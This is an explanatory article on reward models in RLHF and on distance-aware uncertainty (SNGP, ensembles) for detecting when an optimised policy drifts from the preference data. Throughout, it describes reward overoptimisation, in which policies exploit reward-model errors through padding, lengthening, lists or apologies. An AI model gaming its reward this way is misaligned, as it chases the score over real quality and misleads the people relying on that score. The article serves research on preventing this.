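# Distance-aware uncertainty for reward models as the policy drifts from the preference data

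## How reward models are trained, and why their inputs change during optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and its scores are most reliable for responses that resemble the ones people compared. Training the language model on those scores changes what it writes, sometimes so much that its responses no longer resemble the compared ones. Distance-aware uncertainty methods are designed to detect this by giving each score an uncertainty estimate that rises as a response moves away from the comparison data.

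### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. This is called the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the SFT model usually serves as the reference policy, from which optimisation starts. Demonstrations are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

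The next stage therefore collects comparisons, which make up the preference data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) collected comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the poster, and asked paid labellers to pick the better of two. They released 64,832 labelled pairs.

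To turn choices into scores, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

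The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The new layer computes a weighted sum, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of features, often several thousand numbers long, that the network derives from the prompt and response, and η holds the weights. If φ stays fixed, fitting η is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors.

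The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons provide information only about differences. Adding the same constant C(x) to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all predicted probabilities for that prompt unchanged, which is why *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the model underdetermined. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. Researchers fix the constant by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero, while Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Part of the uncertainty about a single score concerns this constant, which comparisons cannot determine, so the meaningful quantity is the uncertainty about the difference in score between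 two responses to the same prompt.

### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution that gives more probability to high-scoring responses.

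A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution over responses differs from that of the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

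That second worry is an instance of covariate shift, in which a model's inputs change between training and use but the rule linking each input to its correct answer stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, which it never saw in training. In RLHF, the inputs are prompts with their responses, and the rule is people's judgement. Optimisation changes the responses, while people's judgement stays the same. Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures the reward model only on the old distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the name "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between the quality of the model's predictions on that distribution and under the optimised policy.

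Some shift is present even before optimisation begins because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the annotated responses generally do not come from the SFT model. Optimisation then adds a more awkward shift, because the reward model's own scores determine where the new inputs lie. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model's misspecification as "decision-dependent" for this reason. The optimiser searches for high scores, regardless of whether a score is high because the response is good or because the reward model is wrong about it.

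Suppose a policy generates three summaries of a post. A is accurate and short, B is accurate but clumsy, and C is long and padded. The reward model's score for each summary is the summary's true quality plus the model's error.

| Response | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | +1.4 | 2.2 |

The reward model's errors average zero across the three summaries, but best-of-3 selection returns C, which has the largest error and the lowest quality. C's quality is 0.8, whereas choosing at random would give an average quality of 1.43. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people will prefer C to A 73% of the time, but the true figure is 23%. Reinforcement learning would have the same effect more gradually, by moving probability towards C and similar responses.

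Selection does not always have such bad results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked through the mildest case, in which the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. If a response scores t points above average, its true quality is on average t × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) above average. When the two variances are equal, the expected gain in true quality is half the gain in score. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

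Something else must make quality fall, and Gao and colleagues expected it to be mainly the reward model's failure outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better among the compared responses, the reward model learns to reward length without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where people want more. They call this extremal Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is the main argument for tying uncertainty to distance from the data, but they offered it as an interpretation of their curves and had not tested it separately. Their derivation also allows for quality to fall because of noise that breaks the assumptions above.

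Reward models also pick up some errors directly from their training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that earned reward in the preference data but does not matter in use. In its two-point example, optimisation lowers true acceptance even though the reward looked predictive in training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of the problem to a reward model that had learned to score responses containing apologies highly. Because apologies are common in ordinary text, this kind of error can occur close to the training data.

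### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's uncertainty can come from chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

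Preference data contain both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When the researchers on the Reddit project judged the same pairs of summaries, they agreed with one another 73% of the time. Collecting a thousand more labels for a pair they disagreed on would measure the split more precisely but not remove it, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose that no summary in the preference data is a numbered list. The reward model will still score a numbered list, though labellers might like or hate the format. A modest number of comparisons that include numbered lists would show which, so this uncertainty is epistemic.

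A Bradley-Terry probability of 50% may mean that people are evenly divided (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the reward model has too little relevant data to predict their preference (epistemic uncertainty). A standard reward model outputs a single number per response, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty altogether, as *RewardUQ* (2026) stresses. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for detecting policy drift. A penalty on aleatoric uncertainty would push the policy away from questions on which people disagree, even when the responses are similar to those in the preference data.

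More preference labels reduce epistemic uncertainty about a response's score only if they are informative about that score. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, includes an explicit term for the shift between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses. Additional relevant comparisons can improve the reward model's fit on its training distribution, and comparisons of responses closer to what the policy now writes can reduce the shift.

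The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can separate two classes whose overlap seemed random. In preference data, the labeller's identity could be such a feature. If two groups have steady but opposite tastes, a model that is told which group is judging can learn part of what looked like noise. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes personalised reward models built on this idea.

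### Overoptimisation

To measure what happens when optimisation goes too far, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices. This is called overoptimisation, where the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

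Using human labels to map the effect in detail would have been too expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, with n as high as 60,000. Because scoring responses with the gold model was inexpensive, they could track its score, the experiment's measure of true quality, throughout optimisation.

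With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but did not overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues also fitted curves relating the gold score to the KL divergence from the initial policy.

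The design has an obvious weakness, which is that it uses a gold model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues warned that the results might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. If the gold model and its proxies make the same mistake, the experiment can't detect it. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. The 2020 result was coarse, but it matters because it shows the same rise and fall in quality with human judges.

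Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design to study how much additional data would help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised the peak by slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, √log M fits the results only slightly better than log M, but the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M.

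The theoretical explanation from Aouad and colleagues starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If the qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected best of 2M draws is at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, and the data provide no information about responses outside that set. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this bound from about 3.8 standard deviations to about 5.2. Independence is a strong assumption because it rules out learning about one response from a similar one, which is the purpose of a reward model. The experiments do not depend on this assumption, but they too use a model in place of people, and tests with human preferences and actual policy training are left to future work.

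*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation beyond the original pipeline, in inference-time selection and in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues now describe the problem as decision-making under a misspecified model. The reward model is trained on one distribution of responses and the optimised policy produces another, so good average accuracy on the first guarantees little about accuracy on the second. The errors that matter are those on the responses that optimisation selects. One remedy they describe is to optimise r(x, y) − λ·s(x, y) instead of the score r(x, y) alone, where s(x, y) measures how uncertain the score is and λ sets how cautious to be. The general formula does not specify how to compute s.

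## What it means for an uncertainty estimate to be distance-aware

For s(x, y) to detect policy drift, it should stay low on responses like the ones people compared and rise as the policy's responses move away from them. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) defined this property for classifiers, which assign each input to one of K classes. They tested their classifiers on photographs and chatbot requests.

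Write X_IND for the region of inputs that the training data cover, and p(y|x) for the classifier's predicted probabilities. The prediction is distance-aware if some summary of it, u(x), such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND)), with d(x, X_IND) = E‖x − x′‖²

where v is a monotonic function and the average E runs over inputs x′ from the training domain. With v increasing, an input farther from the training data gets a higher uncertainty, whichever class the model predicts for it. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a longer version of the same work, averaged the distance itself instead of its square.

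Taken literally, the 2020 formula can assign less uncertainty to a point far from any data than to one surrounded by data, because it averages squared distance over the whole training set. Suppose the training inputs form two equal, tight clusters on a line, at −10 and +10. The midpoint, where there are no data, has a mean squared distance of 100, while a point in the middle of either cluster has one of 200, so the formula makes the midpoint less uncertain. With unsquared distances, the two points tie. People want a distance-aware estimate to be sensitive to the nearest data, and the standard example of a distance-aware model, described below, behaves that way even though it doesn't satisfy the formula.

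### The worst-case argument

Liu et al. argued that good uncertainty estimates must be distance-aware. Their example is a chatbot that answers questions about the weather. Users can type anything, but the training data contain only weather requests. The true probabilities therefore have an in-domain part, which the model can learn, and an out-of-domain part, which the training data don't constrain.

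To compare forecasts they used strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises only by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score, based on the squared error between forecast and outcome, is one. No amount of in-domain data makes it possible to minimise the expected loss over all inputs, so they minimised the worst case instead, as if an adversary chose the out-of-domain probabilities after seeing the forecast. With two classes, a forecast of 90% risks a squared error of 0.81 if the adversary picks the other class. A forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25 either way, and every other forecast has a worse worst case. The best overall forecast is then

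p(y|x) = p(y|x, in-domain) · P(in-domain) + (1/K) · P(out-of-domain)

If the model's in-domain forecast is 90% and the input has a 30% chance of being in-domain, the forecast with the best worst-case score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%. The same solution holds for a broad family of scoring rules, including the logarithmic score.

The formula for the optimal forecast contains P(in-domain), so a forecaster provably cannot reach the optimum without an estimate of it. Liu and colleagues argued informally in 2020 that estimating this probability requires a good notion of how far an input lies from the training data, but a density estimate or a separately trained detector might also provide the estimate.

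The adversary is also a strong assumption. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues conceded that the uniform forecast is conservative, because a classifier trained on trucks can make a useful prediction about a pickup truck even if its training photographs included none. Reward models likewise score many unfamiliar responses sensibly. But optimisation selects responses for their high scores, including those that are high by mistake, so the worst case is more relevant to RLHF than to classifying images from a street camera.

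### Why ordinary classifiers fail

A standard classifier computes a logit, h(x)·β, where h(x) is the feature vector from the hidden layers and β holds the output weights. With two classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the logit is zero and the prediction switches. Confidence grows with distance from this boundary, even when the input is far from every training example. A logit of 2 gives 88% confidence. Doubling the feature vector raises the logit to 4 and confidence to 98%, and doubling it again raises confidence to 99.97%. The reward model's last layer, η·φ(x, y), has the same form, so its score can also grow without limit as features move along η.

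The two-moons test shows the failure. The training data are two crescents of points on a plane, with 500 points in each, and a third cluster elsewhere on the plane is left out of training. Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of ten ordinary 12-layer networks on the crescents. The ensemble was uncertain along the curve between the crescents but confident nearly everywhere else, including on the third cluster. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) found the same pattern in an ordinary classifier and in evidential deep learning, which predicts a distribution over the class probabilities.

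The maps in the 2020 paper showed variance for the distance-aware models but closeness to a 50% prediction for the ensemble, so they compared different quantities. Plotting the probability-based measure for every model made the decision boundary more visible in the distance-aware models' maps too. The 2022 version used a probability-based measure throughout, and the ensemble was still confident about the third cluster while the distance-aware network was not.

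### The Gaussian process as the model case

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before any data arrive, its value at every input has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and a kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes this correlation depend only on distance, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2) in suitable units. After training, the variance at a new input x is

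u(x) = 1 − kᵀVk

where the vector k lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and V is a matrix that the training data determine. Far from all the data, every entry of k approaches zero and the variance approaches 1.

With a single noise-free training point, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−distance²). The variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1, 0.98 at 2 and 0.9999 at 3, where it is almost at its maximum of 1. As the policy drifts, a penalty based on the variance is therefore nearly the same for a response somewhat beyond the data as for one extremely far away. A longer kernel length scale makes the variance level off farther from the data, but it also makes the estimate less sensitive near the data.

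Gaussian processes on raw inputs generalise poorly when the inputs have many dimensions, as images and text do. The usual remedy is to apply the Gaussian process to a neural network's features, but this works only if distances between features still correspond to distances between inputs.

### How SNGP works

This gives two conditions for a distance-aware network. The output layer's uncertainty must reflect distance in feature space, and the hidden layers must roughly preserve the distances between inputs:

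L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂

The lower bound stops the network from mapping distinct inputs to the same features, a failure known as feature collapse. The upper bound prevents trivial changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

The 2020 paper's method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes a standard network in two places to meet these conditions. The first is the hidden layers. After each training step, the algorithm estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit c, the algorithm scales the matrix down so that its norm is c. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If every g stretches distances by at most a factor α below 1, a stack of m blocks satisfies the two-sided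 bound with L₁ = (1 − α)^m and L₂ = (1 + α)^m.

That guarantee is loose. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, it still allows the network to shrink one distance 4,096-fold and expand another 130-fold. Networks can't preserve distances exactly anyway, because they usually compress inputs into fewer dimensions, and a very tight limit would let each block barely transform its input. Liu and his co-authors needed c = 6 for image networks, far above the range the theorem covers. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses the same value.

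The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. An exact one requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example, at a cost that grows with the cube of their number. SNGP instead converts h(x) into D random Fourier features,

Φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(−W·h(x) + b)

where the algorithm draws W and b at random once and then freezes them. The inner product of two inputs' Φ vectors approximates the RBF kernel between their hidden features. The logit is Φ(x)·β, so β holds the only trainable weights in this layer, and D is typically 1,024. The approximation introduces small periodic ripples, which means that the variance does not rise perfectly smoothly with distance.

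In the last pass through the training data, the algorithm also builds a covariance matrix Σ for β by Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best weights. For two classes,

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Φᵢ Φᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over training examples and pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. Each example reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its own features. The weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a 50% prediction and about 0.01 for a 99% one, so examples that the model classifies confidently reduce it much less. The variance therefore depends on more than distance.

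For a new input, one forward pass gives Φ, from which SNGP computes the logit Φ·β and the variance ΦᵀΣΦ. It can then combine them by dividing the logit by √(1 + (π/8) · variance). A logit of 3 gives a probability of 95% with no variance and 93% with a variance of 1. Far from the data, the probability falls towards 50% mostly because the logit itself shrinks towards zero as the input's similarity to every training example vanishes. For a reward model, the variance is the more useful output. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so a reward of zero doesn't indicate a lack of preference as a logit of zero does in a classifier.

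### What the tests found

The main test was whether a model trained on one kind of data is more uncertain about foreign inputs than familiar ones. The results below, from the 2022 version, give the probability that a random foreign input receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. CLINC, the chatbot test, has 150 services and 1,500 out-of-scope requests. In the bacteria test, a model trained on gene sequences from 10 classes of bacteria must recognise sequences from 60 other classes as foreign.

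| Trained on → foreign inputs | Ordinary network | Ensemble of ordinary networks | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CLINC → out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.964 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Known → unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.671 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

SNGP roughly matched the ensembles and ran much faster, taking 17 milliseconds per sentence on the chatbot test compared with 84 for an ensemble of ten. But on the photographs, all of the gain came from the output layer, and spectral normalisation added nothing. On the bacteria, every method did badly.

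Spectral normalisation helped on the chatbot test, although Liu and his co-authors applied it to only one layer of BERT, the pretrained language model they used. They judged that the other layers had already learned to preserve distances during pretraining and that further constraints might harm accuracy. So for text, the distance-preserving half of the method depends largely on pretraining, which does not guarantee a two-sided bound.

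The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that SNGP leaves out the uncertainty between different solutions. Another training run might fit the data equally well with quite different features, and SNGP's variance covers only the output weights on top of one set of features. Ensembles of SNGP models partly address this and raised the chatbot result to 0.973.

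*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) also applies SNGP to a reward model. Its preference model, SNGP-PM, is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 4,096 random features and spectral normalisation on a single linear layer in the last block. One version averaged 87.3% accuracy on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, two collections of test comparisons, so a reward model can evidently still work with the new output layer. But accuracy on fixed comparisons is not evidence that the variance rises when a policy drifts, or that it rises where the scores are wrong.

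### Calibration, outliers and label noise

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If someone shuffles each pair of responses, a reward model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty is the same for every input, so it doesn't depend on distance. Conversely, multiplying every variance by ten ruins calibration but doesn't change how inputs rank by uncertainty. For this reason, the 2022 paper recommends setting the overall scale of the variance on held-out data.

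Outlier detection only determines whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A detector can be separate from the model's predictions, and it can score well in the table above just by ranking one unfamiliar dataset above one familiar one. Distance awareness requires uncertainty to keep rising as inputs move from familiar to unfamiliar, which matters for policy drift because the policy moves in small steps. Yoon and Kim connected the two ideas by fitting a normal distribution to each class's features and multiplying the logits by a density score between 0 and 1. If an input has lower density than every training example, its score is 0 and all classes get equal probabilities.

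Label noise can be high even close to the preference data. A pair of typical Reddit summaries on which labellers split evenly lies near both the data and the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that distance from the boundary is the right measure for finding such ambiguous cases, but recommended distance from the data where the inputs are likely to shift and mistakes are serious.

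### Three choices behind any distance

The definition requires a "suitable" distance but does not specify one. To apply it to reward models, one must choose a space for representing responses, a reference set to measure from, and a metric.

A response's distance from the reference data depends on how the features are scaled, which features are measured, and which reference set is used. For example, suppose the responses in the preference data average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 100, and one heading, with a standard deviation of one. Response A has 300 words and one heading, and response B has 200 words and seven headings. In raw counts, A is 100 away from the average response and B is only 6 away. In standard deviations, A is 1 away and B is 6 away. If only length is measured, B's distance is zero. If the reference set is instead SFT responses that average 200 words and seven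 headings, B is at its centre.

Real feature spaces have thousands of dimensions, but the same choices arise. Distance between strings of words is a poor measure of difference in meaning, since adding "not" can reverse what a sentence means, while a complete rewording may preserve it. A common alternative is to measure distance between the reward model's features, but these were trained to predict preferences and may omit information that did not help with that.

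Work on reward models uses the preference data, the SFT responses or samples from the initial policy as reference sets. Only distance from the preference data directly reflects where the reward model had labels to learn from. Distance from the other two measures how far the policy has moved, which can increase even as the policy gets closer to the preference data. In the Reddit project, for example, a policy that came to write more like the posters would move away from its starting point and towards summaries that labellers had judged.

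## Why ensemble disagreement can miss policy drift

*RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant approach to estimating reward-model uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, fitted to the same task from different random starting points. Many parameter settings fit the same comparisons about equally well but can give different scores to responses unlike the compared ones, so the spread of the members' scores serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This spread doesn't measure distance from the preference data, so it can detect policy drift only if the members disagree more as the policy's responses move away from that data.

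### Combining the members' scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of k members into a single reward:

- Mean: m(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- Worst case: minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- Mean minus a multiple of the variance: m(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − m(x, y))²

The mean does not account for disagreement, while the other two rules are forms of pessimism. Suppose four ensemble members score three responses whose true qualities are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C.

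| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 1.0, 1.5, 2.5, 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| C | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because one ensemble member scores B far too high, while both pessimistic rules correctly rank A above B. But all three rules rank C first, because every member overestimates C's reward by about the same amount.

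The minimum and the variance also require the members to share a zero point, which comparisons alone don't determine. If one member scored every response to a prompt two points higher than the others did, the minimum would usually exclude that member's scores, and the variance would partly measure an arbitrary offset. Eisenstein and colleagues penalize the sum of each pair's scores to prevent this.

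### Members built from one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the initial output layer and the order of the data.

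With best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, neither pessimistic rule overoptimised, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

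They also tracked the variance between members during PPO. When the policy optimised the mean, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. So disagreement can respond to policy drift, and penalising it steers the policy away from responses on which the members differ. But the penalty does not discourage errors that all the members make. As in the original experiment, errors that the gold model shares with the smaller models also go undetected.

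*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports a much less encouraging result with human labels. Gleave and Irving made copies of a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, gave each a new random output layer and fine-tuned each on its own random half of the data. They then used the variance between the copies' predictions to choose which comparisons of Reddit summaries to label. If the variance reflected missing knowledge, these labels should have been more useful than randomly chosen ones. But after 4,096 labels, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

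To check whether the variance was at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with draws from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probabilities exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members, and the highest value was 0.36, with 42 members. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but did not test this by varying the pretraining. They also didn't optimise a policy, so the weak correlation was not measured under policy drift.

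*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later found that one network with three linear output heads reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, with far fewer computing resources. This may mean that fine-tuning a whole network several times from the same starting point adds little useful diversity.

### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant and writing news summaries consistent with the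 article.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 percentage points).

The differences appeared once a reward model selected responses. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, compared with 0.67 for unselected summaries. Two models picked the same summary 43% of the time when they had the same pretraining and 26% of the time when they didn't. During RLHF, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries also became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different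 pretraining.

Ensembles of five reward models used some of this diversity to select better responses. The table gives the share of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the SFT model, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

| Task | Different pretraining | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 90.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
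| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 77.9% |

The judge here was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second judge, PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preference labels. PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse on both tasks, but its ratings showed a significant advantage for varied pretraining only on the Reddit summaries. It detected more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning than the first judge did.

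Varied pretraining did not prevent overoptimisation. On assistant replies, with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the first judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models. For averaged ensembles, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with shared pretraining and from 1.75 to 1.22 with varied pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried two pessimistic ways of combining the ensemble's rewards, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, but the plain mean usually did as well as either. If disagreement had reliably marked the harmful responses, penalising it should have helped more.

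### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways the policies' responses had come to differ sharply from the preference data, to see what the ensembles had failed to detect. They trained policies against the individual members of a varied-pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models and against the members' mean.

On the assistant task, about 50% of responses were lists when the policy was trained against the ensemble, and the same was true for three of its members individually. In the preference data, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of Reddit summaries and of the longest passage copied from the post, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On the news task, the policies trained against each member wrote shorter summaries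 with fewer numbers, which left less room for errors but also gave less information.

The effect on length and the loss of numbers appeared under all five members, but lists were more common under some than others. The plots track the form of the responses, not the spread of the members' scores, so they show that optimising against different members led to similar behaviour but not how closely the members agreed on each response. People also did not judge whether the lists were worse than the answers they replaced.

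### The case for measuring distance

Eisenstein and colleagues explained the shared failures by how the members extrapolate. Their case for distance-aware uncertainty has four premises:

1. Optimisation moves the policy away from the preference data.
2. The members extrapolate in the same wrong direction there.
3. The ensemble treats their agreement as low uncertainty.
4. A measure of shift from the annotated responses would rise even though the members agree.

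Their experiments support the claim that the policy moves away from the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also analyses overoptimisation as a distribution shift from the SFT model whose replies people compared. But a distribution can shift without producing any unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the assistant reward models on about 22,000 comparisons, or 44,000 responses. If 8% of those responses were lists, the training data contained around 3,500 lists. A measure applied to one response at a time might therefore not flag a list as unusual, even after lists had grown to half of the policy's output.

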